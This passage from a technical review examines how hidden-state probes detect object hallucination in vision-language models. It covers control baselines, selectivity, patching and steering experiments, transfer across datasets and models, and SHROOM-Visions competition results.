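Two papers give good reason to expect such differences between objects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) traces hallucination partly to biases that models learn from their training data. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) uses two cues to estimate how likely a model is to hallucinate an absent object: how often it occurs alongside an object in the image, and how much the two look alike. For example, a model is more likely to hallucinate a fork in an image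 of a dining table than in an image of a surfboard.

A lookup table of object names misses context such as an object's position in the caption, whether it is repeated, and which other objects are mentioned. A stronger baseline would train a text classifier on the whole caption, with the object marked, but without the image or hidden states. This is similar to the question-only classifier that helps expose question-type shortcuts. If a probe outperforms this baseline, it is using information the classifier didn't extract from the caption, although the gain could still come from better use of the same text. The text classifier can't detect when something in the image looks like the named object, so a probe should be able to outperform it in those cases.

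Researchers can also remove the identity shortcut through their choice of data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* trains probes for one object at a time, asking the same question about images that do and don't contain it. If the object is a fork, the word "fork" appears in every example, so it can't help the probe predict the label. The experiment labels whether the object is present, not whether the model is wrong, but the same design would work for errors. The probe can still use the scene to predict the label if most of the pictures with forks show dinner tables.

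Chen and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the image with a grey one, and this test is just as easy to run on a trained probe. The probe and the caption stay the same, and only the hidden states change. If the probe still separates real objects from hallucinated ones, it must be using the text.

Shuffled labels check for a different problem, which is whether the probe's result comes from the probe rather than from the hidden states. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes on LLaVA-NeXT's representations to recognise and count objects and to judge their arrangement, then repeated the training with the labels in random order. The probes did poorly on the shuffled labels, as they should. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) turns the comparison into a number called selectivity:

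$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A control task assigned a random answer from A to D to each of 191 multiple-choice questions. Across five versions of a vision-language model, a probe for the answer letter had a selectivity (accuracy on the real answers minus accuracy on the random ones) above 25 points at one position in the input and below 10 at another.

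Random control labels can inflate a probe's selectivity if they don't keep the base rate of the real labels. In those 191 questions, A was the right answer 71 times, so always choosing A would be right 37% of the time on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones. A probe that had learned nothing could therefore show a selectivity of 12 points. The distortion would be worse for hallucinations. With a base rate of 20%, a detector that never flags anything is 80% accurate on the real labels and 50% accurate on coin-toss labels. Shuffling the real labels avoids this problem because it keeps the base rate the same. Using AUROC instead of accuracy also avoids it.

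However, shuffling the labels won't reveal a position shortcut. It breaks every link to the label, including the one with position, so a probe that used only position would fail on the shuffled labels and look sound. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose control tasks both papers follow, used a more demanding version for text models, in which they gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. For object hallucination, that would mean, for instance, labelling every bench a hallucination and every dog real, then testing on new captions. A probe that learns these arbitrary labels easily could also have learned which objects are usually hallucinated, so its score on the real labels should be compared with the object identity baseline.

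## Whether the model holds the right answer inside

A probe can correctly flag an invented bench whether or not the model "knew" there was no bench. The model's error has three possible explanations. The image encoder may have missed the relevant detail, so the hidden states don't show whether there is a bench. The hidden states may contain that information, but the answer may not depend on it. Or the model may represent a bench that isn't there, for example because it mistook a railing for one.

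A presence probe, trained on whether an object is in the image, would behave differently in each case. An error probe, trained on whether the model's answer is wrong, could succeed in all three:

| What went wrong | Presence probe | Error probe |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder missed the detail | Can only guess from the rest of the scene | Can detect weak evidence, or use a shortcut such as token position |
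| The information is there but unused | Finds no bench | Can detect that the evidence and the answer disagree |
| The model represents a false bench | Finds a bench | Has to rely on other clues, such as how often benches are hallucinated |

A high AUROC for detecting hallucinations therefore doesn't show that the model holds the right answer. Yes/no questions allow a stricter test, because reversing a wrong answer gives the right one. For most of the models that Kogilathota and colleagues tested, only about half of the flagged answers were hallucinations. If precision was similar on the yes/no questions, reversing every flagged answer would have introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

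### Measuring how often evidence goes unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors are of the second kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, giving the models a list of possible answers. A typical error would be calling a red traffic light green.

Their probe reads the image tokens inside a box around the object, so the question can't affect what it finds. At every layer, it uses the logit lens to rank the vocabulary for each of these tokens, and scores "red" by the share of competing colour words that rank below it. A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes find it. Against human annotations, the two probes together had an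 AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors where the evidence is there but unused, $m$ the share where the probes find no evidence, and $m_-$ the same share after the researchers add noise to the object. They assume that when the evidence is truly missing, the probes fail to find it at least as often as they do on the noisy images. Then $m \ge m_-(1-\mu)$, which gives

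$$\mu \ge 1-\frac{m}{m_-}$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that $m_-$ was about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The bound depends on the assumption, which context could violate. If the image tokens identify a banana, "yellow" may rank high even when the encoder has lost the colour. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the noisy images couldn't be used to measure how often this happens.

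The right answer can also score high without ranking first. If "green" ranks first among the eleven colours and "red" second, "red" still scores about 0.9. The probe could count that as evidence for red, although the image tokens favour the model's wrong answer, green. Some of the "unused" evidence may therefore be ambiguous.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) avoids the problem of context by comparing pictures of the same object in a usual and an unusual colour, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. The hidden states for the two pictures differed well before the layer where the visual answer overtakes the expected one. The size of the difference hardly predicted whether the model answered correctly (AUROC 0.528 over 3,451 cases), and in LLaVA-1.5-13B the difference was larger when the model got the colour wrong. This is good evidence that the encoder had not simply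 missed the colour, although two hidden states can differ without either containing "blue" in a form that later layers can use.

Veikherman and colleagues also tried to get the models to use the evidence. They multiplied the attention weight on the object's region by about 7 at every layer and head, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The gap supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained. The method also needs someone to mark the object's location, and it made nearly 5% of the correct answers wrong.

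### Objects that aren't there

All of those questions were about objects in the picture. A bench the model invented is a harder case because no single region of the image shows that the bench is absent, so a probe has to infer this from the lack of evidence across the whole image.

*NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder by itself on POPE questions that the full model got wrong. The encoder identified whether the object was present with high accuracy. This counts against the first explanation, but the questions came from POPE's random setting, where the absent objects are usually easy to rule out.

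Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied the logit lens at the last query token and found that the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's. These rates are weaker evidence that the models hold the right answer than they appear, because nearly all of LLaVA's cases were false "no" answers. When LLaVA wrongly answered "yes", the error that matters for object hallucination, "no" almost never ranked first in the middle layers.

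A model whose middle layers favour "yes" for almost every question would produce the same pattern. Zhang's figures for the other two models conflict. According to the text, "no" came first in under 5% of false "yes" answers, but the counts in the results imply about half.

Zhang also added the middle layer's scores to LLaVA's final ones. This corrected 122 of the 142 false "no" answers where the middle layers had favoured "yes". It also corrected 6 of the 7 where they hadn't, but none of the 51 false "yes" answers. A general push towards "yes" would produce this pattern. Zhang doesn't claim an overall gain in accuracy.

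### Looking for a false bench

In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the third kind of error. They trained a linear probe to estimate, at every token of a conversation with LLaVA, which objects the model represents as being in the image. The probe's input is the vector that enters the first layer, joined with the hidden states from all the layers.

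Tan and colleagues show the result for one photograph, which contains a skateboarder but no bench. LLaVA's description mentions two benches. The probe's output for "bench" is high around the word "benches", and also at some of the image tokens, before LLaVA has written anything. They conclude that the hallucination may start when the model processes the image.

The labels make this conclusion doubtful. Tan and colleagues labelled an object as present if LLaVA mentioned it in its own description, whether or not it was in the photograph. The probe therefore learned to predict what LLaVA will mention. A high output for "bench" may mean that the image tokens represent a bench, or only that they represent a skate park and LLaVA tends to mention benches when describing skate parks.

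Still, something about the picture must have raised the output at the image tokens. To test whether it was a false bench, the researchers could train the probe on objects that are in the images and then apply it to hallucinated ones. They would also need many more examples, since one conversation can't show how common the pattern is.

Other evidence suggests that models misread parts of an image. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' masking experiment, for example, LLaVA-1.5-7B called a ceramic-looking area a bowl. In such cases, it would be odd to say that the model knew the object was absent.

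### Answers about an image the model never received

Vision-language models often answer questions about an image even when they haven't been given one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether hidden states show when a model that has the image is answering as if it were missing.

They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image a "mirage" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and a non-mirage if the response without the image was that the model couldn't answer. They left out the cases in between. To stop the probe from relying on the topic, they also used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question four times, then paired wordings of the same question, about the same image, whose responses had opposite labels.

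The table shows accuracy for probes trained on these pairs; guessing would score 50%. The first number in each cell is for Ovis2.5-2B and the second for Qwen3-VL-32B. The text baseline is a simple classifier that uses only the words of the response.

| Questions | Text baseline | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 62%, 59% | 75%, 72% | 97%, 96% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 58%, 55% | 65%, 58% | 91%, 79% |
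| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 67%, 45% | 68%, 57% | 71%, 76% |

The linear probe clearly beats the text baseline on VQA-RAD, but some of the other gaps are too small to mean much with test sets of at most 100 examples. When the researchers trained on all their examples instead of matched pairs, the text baseline beat the linear probe on every set of questions.

The difference probe's scores are less impressive than they look, because the probe is partly recovering the rule that produced its labels. Its input is the hidden state with the image minus the hidden state without it, and the label comes from comparing the same two runs. If the model's response without the image is that it can't answer, the two hidden states will naturally be far apart.

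Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. They suspect that the second kind dominates on VQA-RAD, because nearly all of its questions need the image and the wording gives few clues to the answer. But many VQA-RAD questions have yes/no answers, which a model can guess without representing any image. Their labels record whether the image seems to have mattered, not whether the answer was right, so the probe can't show that a model holds the right answer internally.

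*To See or To Please* (2026) gives a clearer case of unused information by replacing the real image with a blank one. In 28.1% of its test pairs, a linear probe could distinguish the two images at every layer with at least 99% accuracy, and the blank image made statements such as "the image is black" more likely, but the model still invented an answer. So the model can contain the information that the image is blank without using it in its answer, although a blank image is much easier to recognise than a missing bench.

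### What an AUROC of 0.94 measures

The probe in *Beyond Text-Dominance* estimates whether text, image or audio will determine a model's answer. Each training example deliberately combines conflicting inputs, such as text about a bird, a picture of a vehicle and a recording of a musical instrument. The model has to choose which of the three the example is about, and the probe learns to predict the choice from the last token's hidden state.

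The researchers then applied the probe to POPE without further training, and used its estimate for text as the hallucination score. The AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 0.99 for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and 0.87 for Qwen3-Omni-30B, averaging 0.94. The AUPRCs were 0.51, 0.83 and 0.53, against base rates of 2%, 5% and 8%.

The correct answer in this test is always "no", so anything that predicts the model's answer will also detect its hallucinations. A detector that read the answer would have a perfect AUROC of 1. The last token's hidden state determines the answer, so a probe on it can score very well without any information about whether the answer is right.

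A probe trained on conflicts between inputs still separates "yes" from "no" on POPE, which suggests that a false "yes" tends to come from a state in which text outweighs the image. The model may be ignoring good visual evidence, or it may have none and fall back on the text. Running the probe on questions whose correct answer is "yes" would help show whether it detects errors. If it does, it should give low scores to correct "yes" answers and high scores to false "no" answers.

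### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Because a probe learns from labels that the model never sees, it can find information that the model's later layers ignore. Suppose the model prefers "yes" to "no" by a margin of $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, and a presence probe computes $w\cdot h$. Moving the hidden state a distance $t$ in some direction $v$ changes the two by

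$$\Delta_{\text{answer}}=t\,(u\cdot v),\qquad \Delta_{\text{probe}}=t\,(w\cdot v)$$

If $v$ is at right angles to $u$ but not to $w$, the probe's output can switch from "present" to "absent" while the answer stays the same. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to $u$, so many directions could carry such information. Later steps might still move information from an earlier layer into a direction that affects the answer, so only an experiment can show whether the model uses it.

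The pixels of a photograph also contain the information that there is no bench, and a good enough classifier can extract it, but that doesn't mean the photograph knows it. In the card puzzles studied by Dai and colleagues, probes identified the right cards better than they predicted a valid answer. Dai and colleagues don't conclude that the model had solved the puzzle internally.

Information that a probe reads accurately from the hidden states may not come from the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tested fourteen models on questions about the positions of objects. Vertical position was the easiest to read from the hidden states, but it was also the only type of position for which the models' answers didn't depend on the image. The answers instead reflected which objects are usually above others.

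### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing the activations that contain it and checking whether the answer changes. One common method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. None of the three probe studies (Tan, Ben-Levi and *Beyond Text-Dominance*) tests its probe this way, and Veikherman and colleagues changed attention rather than the information their probe reads.

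Zhang patched hidden states from questions the model had answered correctly into questions it had got wrong. At the best combination of layer and position, this corrected none of 50 LLaVA errors, none of 44 Qwen errors and one of 50 InternVL3 errors. Zhang concludes that the answer in the middle layers doesn't cause the final one.

That conclusion is hard to accept because Zhang required the two questions to have different correct answers. If the model wrongly says "no", the copied state must come from a question whose correct answer is "no". If the state carried that answer, copying it would reinforce the error, and the experiment would show no effect.

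Patching one position at a time may also be too small a change to affect the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* found that patching the last token did not change answers, but patching the whole sequence did, because the models spread visual information over many tokens. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found similar redundancy on POPE, where deleting a random 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

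Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, exchanged hidden states in three models. Probes could read the evidence for the right answer in the intermediate layers, but only exchanging the late states changed the answer. The information therefore becomes readable before it has much influence on the answer.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing a hallucination probe. They trained logistic regressions on attention heads to recognise hallucinations, then shifted the heads' outputs against the direction each probe had learned. This reduced false "yes" answers on POPE in every model they tried, so the direction has some influence on the answer.

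Scaling down the outputs of whole model components worked better. The researchers picked attention and feed-forward blocks whose influence was stronger when the model hallucinated. Weakening them cut hallucinations by 40% to 76% in five models and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The error counts are small, though. LLaVA-1.6-7B's rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0% on a test of 400 questions, or from at most 20 errors to at most 12. Still, the comparison suggests that a probe's direction captures only part of what drives a hallucination.

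Steering can make a model more accurate without making it invent fewer objects. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, added vectors to selected attention heads to make answers more truthful and more sensitive to the image. They computed these vectors from average differences between activations, without training a probe. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions rose from 81.4% to 86.8%. But recall rose from 73% to 87% while precision fell slightly, which implies that the model called about 13% of absent objects present, up from about 10%. The accuracy gain came mainly from the model answering "yes" more often, though steering did reduce hallucination in captions.

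### The case for and against "the model knows"

The evidence that the model holds the right answer inside is strongest for questions about visible objects. For example, the colour of a blue banana affects the hidden states as much when the model gets it wrong as when it gets it right. Directing the model's attention to the right region of the image corrects some errors without adding any information. Models also often deny their own hallucinations when asked about them separately, which is hard to explain if the encoder never captured the fact. Shifting activations along a probe's direction changes some answers, so the model uses at least part of the information the probe detects.

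The case against the model holding the right answer is strongest for invented objects. Zhao and colleagues' probe, which answered POPE's questions itself, gives a rough idea of how much better a model could do with information it already has. It made about a quarter fewer errors than LLaVA in the random setting, but only about a tenth fewer in the adversarial one. A better probe might recover more, but both figures are far below the 84% that Veikherman and colleagues estimated for attributes. Some of the improvement may also come from the probe learning from its labels how COCO's annotators use words such as "bench".

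"Knows" also implies that the model could act on the information, which a probe can't establish. In most attribute errors, the two models tested probably encoded the right answer but didn't use it. For invented objects, all three explanations remain possible, and the right one probably varies between hallucinations. To show that a model knew a bench was absent, a presence probe trained on true labels would have to indicate no bench when the model names one, and shifting the hidden states along that probe's direction would have to remove the bench from the output without removing real objects.

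## Transfer to new datasets and new models

Someone who downloads a trained probe usually wants to run it on images, questions or even a model it wasn't trained on. These changes cause different problems, so success with one is little evidence of success with the others.

| What changes | Example | Do the old weights still make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The images | From COCO photographs to another collection | Yes |
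| The task or the kind of error | From invented objects in captions to wrong yes/no answers | Yes, but the errors may look different inside the model |
| The model whose hidden states the probe reads | From MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA-1.5 | Not without alignment |
| The writer of the text | Qwen3-VL reads an answer that Gemma 3 wrote | Yes |

Studies that fit a new probe for each setting don't test transfer. Yang and colleagues fitted a separate verifier to each model, and Miyazato and colleagues trained and tested EnsemHalDet separately on each dataset and model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hidden-state version of EnsemHalDet scored 0.86 on CRAG-MM and 0.76 on MMMU-Pro. Training a new probe therefore works in several settings, but a user with no labels for a new dataset needs to know how well an already trained probe works on it.

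### New images

Yang and colleagues ran one such test. They applied the verifier they had fitted to LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions, with the same weights and thresholds, to captions for all 4,500 validation images of NoCaps. People have verified whether particular objects are present or absent in these images. The score counts only objects with a verified label, so a real object that an annotator overlooked is less likely to be counted as a hallucination than under CHAIR.

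The AMBER result is also a transfer, since the verifier's training labels came from COCO. The table shows hallucination rates with the threshold that keeps 90% of real objects in the training data:

| Test images | Without the verifier | With it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 15.4% | 9.7% | 37% |
| AMBER | 7.8% | 4.4% | 44% |
| NoCaps | 6.3% | 5.6% | 11% |

The NoCaps improvement is statistically significant (p = 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the share of captions with an error) but small. The system rewrote 661 captions, and the published rates imply that the number of captions with a verified error fell from about 338 to about 293, a net drop of about 45. Some of the other rewrites may have removed errors in objects without a verified label, and some must have been false alarms.

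Caption length may explain part of the gap. The NoCaps captions average 12 words, compared with about 100 on COCO, so every object comes early. If the verifier has learned to treat early objects as unlikely to be hallucinated, it will flag few of them. NoCaps is also designed to include many objects that COCO doesn't label.

A stricter threshold lowered the NoCaps rate to 3.9%, but CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 104 to 86, compared with 102 at the usual threshold. The share of captions that named at least one object with a verified label also fell, from 84% to 68%, so the system avoided some errors by making fewer claims that could be checked.

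### New tasks

Changing the task usually hurts probe performance more. Both the logistic regression in the FaithSCAN experiments and the last-layer probe that Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse on new kinds of questions or text, even though the model stayed the same.

Duan and colleagues trained their detector on object names in captions and also tried their correction method on the standard yes/no questions in POPE. MiniGPT-4's precision, averaged over the three POPE settings, rose from 60.7% to 61.0%. The method had cut the share of the same model's captions containing a hallucination by over 40%. The difference is partly because the method works by rewriting sentences, and a short answer has little to rewrite. Still, the caption results don't show how well the method would work on yes/no questions.

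As with the text-only probes, such failures could mean that the model has no common signal for unsupported content, or that the probe learned a shortcut instead. If the probe learned a shortcut, more varied training data should help. FaithSCAN's better transfer from VQA v2 is weak evidence for the shortcut explanation.

### Why weights don't carry over to another model

LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one will run on the other without an error. But its output will be meaningless unless the two models happen to encode information in those numbers in the same way.

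There is no reason to expect the 7th number in a hidden state to mean the same thing in two separately trained models, because nothing in training pushes them towards the same order. Swapping the 7th and 2,000th numbers of every hidden state in a model, and rearranging all its weights to match, leaves the text it produces unchanged. But a probe trained on the original model would then multiply each of those two numbers by the weight meant for the other. Shuffling all 4,096 positions would make the probe's direction no better than a random one.

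In general, if a matrix $R$ rotates or reorders the hidden states, the probe has to change with them:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w\cdot h,\qquad\text{but usually}\qquad w\cdot(Rh)\neq w\cdot h$$

Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights are the exception. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so these models may keep nearly the same coordinates.

### ComnHallu, step by step

ComnHallu, the alignment method in TruthPrInt, needs labelled hidden states from the model that the detector trains on. It also needs hidden states from the new model, but these don't have to be labelled. Below, $T$ stands for the training side and $S$ for the new model and dataset.

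First, it centres and normalises each set separately. It subtracts the set's own average $\mu$ and divides by the length of what is left:

$$\tilde h=\frac{h-\mu}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

Next, it runs principal component analysis on each set separately to find the directions in which the states vary most. For the new model, it stacks the $N$ normalised states into a matrix $S$, computes the covariance $S^\top S/(N-1)$, and keeps the eigenvectors with the 64 largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are the columns of the $4{,}096 \times 64$ matrix $K_S$. It computes $K_T$ from the training states in the same way.

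It then compares the two sets of directions:

$$M=K_S^\top K_T$$

Each entry of this 64 × 64 matrix is the cosine between one direction from the new model and one from the training model. Multiplying $K_S$ by this matrix gives the aligned basis $K_SM$.

Finally, it turns every state into 64 numbers. The detector is trained on $\tilde h^\top K_T$ for the training states, then applied to $\tilde h^\top K_SM$ for new ones.

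With one direction on each side instead of 64, $M$ is a single number. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, $M=0.5$, and a new state with a coordinate of 0.8 along its own direction becomes 0.4. If they are at right angles, every new state becomes zero, so the detector cannot distinguish between them.

Miyazato and colleagues' probes improved when PCA reduced each hidden state to 128 numbers, which supports the claim that the leading directions preserve the information about hallucination. This is better support than Duan and colleagues' argument that these directions capture the most variance, since a small but consistent difference could lie in a direction with little variance.

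### With and without alignment

The main test changes the model and the dataset together. Duan and colleagues trained a detector on one model's descriptions of the 3,439 images in CC-Sbu-Align and set its threshold on that data to give a chosen false-positive rate. They then ran the detector, with the same threshold, on another model's captions for COCO images. In one pairing, they trained the detector on MiniGPT-4 and tested it on LLaVA-1.5.

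The detectors transferred poorly without alignment but kept a high ratio of true-positive to false-positive rates with ComnHallu. The comparison appears only as curves, with no AUROCs to compare with the original ones, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. Because the model and the images changed together, it's also unclear how much each contributed to the loss.

It is also unclear which step of ComnHallu produces the improvement. The measure depends on a fixed threshold, so centring alone could improve it a lot. If a linear probe's total averages 0 on the training states and 5 on the new ones, the probe flags almost everything in the new data. Subtracting the new data's average fixes this without aligning any directions. This subtraction would leave AUROC unchanged, which is another reason AUROC results would be useful.

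Duan and colleagues also used a detector trained on MiniGPT-4 to correct the captions of four other models. All the captions describe COCO images, so even the MiniGPT-4 row involves a new dataset:

| Model writing the captions | Captions with a hallucination | Mentions that are hallucinated | Relative reduction in mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.5% → 16.9% | 11.7% → 7.5% | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6% → 10.3% | 6.1% → 3.9% | 36% |
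| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6% → 11.1% | 8.6% → 5.3% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.0% → 6.2% | 4.9% → 3.4% | 31% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 13.2% → 3.2% | 4.8% → 3.0% | 38% |

The detector helps other models about as much as the one it was trained on. A detector should work best on its original model, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting rather than from flagging the right objects. Running the same rewriting procedure with flags placed at random, at the same rate, would test this. The published comparisons are with other correction methods instead, and none of the caption results leave out ComnHallu.

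The InternVL row is also odd because the minimum average number of objects per caption falls from 2.75 before correction to 1.07 after. This minimum is the caption rate divided by the mention rate, since each caption with a hallucination contains at least one hallucinated mention. Either the corrected captions name far fewer objects, or the remaining hallucinations are concentrated in very few captions. If the captions name far fewer objects, the 3.2% would be much less impressive. On MiniGPT-4, the number of objects stayed close to the original, but that check doesn't cover InternVL.

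### Universal directions or related models?

Duan and colleagues conclude that different vision-language models share "generic truthful directions". If this is true, a probe could be reused across models, and separately trained models may learn the same internal representation of being wrong.

The algebra of ComnHallu makes the claim hard to support with these experiments. The aligned basis can be written as

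$$K_SM=(K_SK_S^\top)\,K_T$$

The part in brackets removes everything outside the new model's 64 leading directions. ComnHallu then measures what remains along the *training* model's directions, in the original coordinates, so it never matches directions in one model to those in the other. Shuffling the new model's hidden states as described above would change ComnHallu's output but not the model's text.

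The method therefore works best when the two models already share coordinates. If their leading directions were unrelated, a state in the new model's subspace would keep on average only 64/4,096 (1.6%) of its squared length when projected onto the original model's subspace. MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 all use language models from the Llama family. Successful transfer between them is expected if those language models descend from the same pretrained weights, but more surprising if they come from separately trained generations of Llama.

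Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2.5 use unrelated language models, so they should be the best evidence for universal directions. However, Qwen2-VL-7B's hidden states have about 3,600 dimensions, not 4,096, and $K_S^\top K_T$ isn't defined for matrices with different numbers of rows. The experiment must have included a step that the paper doesn't describe. Until someone explains that step, the Qwen2-VL result is weak evidence in this dispute.

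The poor transfer between datasets also counts against the universal view. If probes for a single model need different weights for HalLoc and VQA v2, it seems unlikely that several models share one direction that detects hallucination on every dataset. Those probes may have learned shortcuts and missed a shared direction, but researchers would still need to find it.

A fairer test would learn the correspondence between two models from data that has nothing to do with hallucination. Both models can read the same image and caption, so their hidden states at the end of each word form natural pairs. A linear map $A$ fitted to minimise

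$$\sum_i\lVert A\,h_i^{\text{new}}-h_i^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

would translate the new model's states into the old model's coordinates, even if the two have different widths. The old probe would then read $w\cdot(Ah^{\text{new}})$. If it worked on models with separately trained language models, and much better than a random direction put through the same map, the case for shared directions would be far stronger. For now, successful adaptation among related models is the safer description.

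### Text that another model wrote

Always probing the same open model, whichever model wrote the answer, avoids the alignment problem. The open model processes the image, the question and the finished answer, and the probe reads its hidden states at the answer's tokens. The probe's weights stay valid because the activations come from the same model used to train the probe. This also works for answers from closed models, since it requires only the image and the text.

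The text-only work on Llama 2 found that one model's hidden states could be used to detect another's errors, but the models were closely related. SHEEP allows a broader test because its model-written answers come from Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. Mickus and colleagues ran all of these answers through LLaVA-NeXT. Their detector, based on HalluShift++, had an F1 of 0.21 on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers, 0.22 on Qwen3-VL's, 0.19 to 0.20 on the other three models', and 0.20 on answers written by people.

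The detector had no real advantage on its own model's text, though its low scores left little room for one. The result for human-written answers is the most useful because *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* keeps those answers out of the training set, while the other writers appear in both training and test data.

That overlap creates a shortcut for probes. If some models hallucinate more than others, a probe can recognise their style and raise its scores for their answers. Mickus and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which model had written an answer from its words and characters alone. On the English answers, its F1 was 0.88 for Qwen3-VL, 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.72 for LLaVA-NeXT, but only 0.43 for InternVL3. Leaving one model out of the training data at a time would show how much the shortcut matters.

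### Probes in SHROOM-Visions

Several teams in the SHROOM-Visions competition used hidden states to find hallucinated spans in SHEEP's answers. The competition ranks systems by three scores. The first is the rank correlation, across an answer's characters, between a system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The second is the same correlation calculated separately for each error type and then averaged. The third is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked.

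Ehsan and colleagues came first in three of the four languages with an ensemble of five vision-language models, each of which marks the doubtful parts of an answer. Four were fine-tuned on SHEEP, and the fifth, a Gemma 4 model, was given only worked examples. The ensemble flags a character in the answer if at least two of the models flag it.

Separately, the team trained probes on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model received the image, the question and SHEEP's answer, with an instruction to look for hallucinations. Qwen3-VL had generated only some of these answers, about a fifth in the randomly sampled part of the dataset, so the probes mostly used its hidden states as it processed other models' text.

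These probes are much larger than ordinary linear probes. They combine hidden states from all layers with the changes between neighbouring layers, and small transformer layers let the response tokens exchange information. The "multi-stage" version has one output that estimates whether the answer contains any hallucination and another that estimates whether each token is hallucinated. The probe assigns a type of error only when both outputs are high.

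The table gives averages over the four languages, on images that weren't in the training data:

| Detector | Correlation | IoU | Correlation, type of error included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Multi-stage probe on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.6, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
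| Multi-stage probe on Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Small, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The probes are about as good as a typical single judge at finding the hallucinated text, but worse than the fine-tuned judges at identifying the type of error. They need only one pass through one model, while the committee needs five. The committee's lead is slightly inflated because the team chose the two-vote rule using these same answers, but the rule also worked well on the competition's hidden test set.

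Adding the probes to the committee didn't improve it overall because they made too many of the same errors as the judges, so the winning system left them out. This slightly weakens the case that hidden states contain evidence a model can't express in words. However, both methods may fail on the same answers because the annotators disagree about them.

Other teams' results show how much depends on the details of the probe. These are the correlations on the competition's test set, ignoring the type of error, as listed in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*:

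| Team and system | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| vroom-vroom: Ehsan and colleagues' committee | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| caml: classifiers on layer 19 of a frozen Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| USP: a text classifier that never sees the image | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CPS Lab: a linear probe on a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Marking nothing | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

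A detector that marks nothing still earns points because some answers contain no hallucinations. The linear probe did no better than a classifier that reads only the text, and in French its point estimates were clearly worse, although the confidence intervals are wide. The caml team's probe did better than both the linear probe and the text-only classifier. A good probe on a recent model therefore probably uses more than the wording, but access to hidden states doesn't guarantee that a probe will do so.

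The human-written answers also help show whether the competition rewarded skill at recognising particular models' text. Across all teams and methods, rankings on those answers correlated with rankings on randomly chosen model answers at 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the language, so most systems that did well on model-written answers also did well on human-written ones. Ehsan and colleagues don't give separate scores for their probes on human-written answers, and they say it remains unclear whether the probes detect anything about how hallucination arises or only exploit surface features of the language.

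## Probes compared with asking the model

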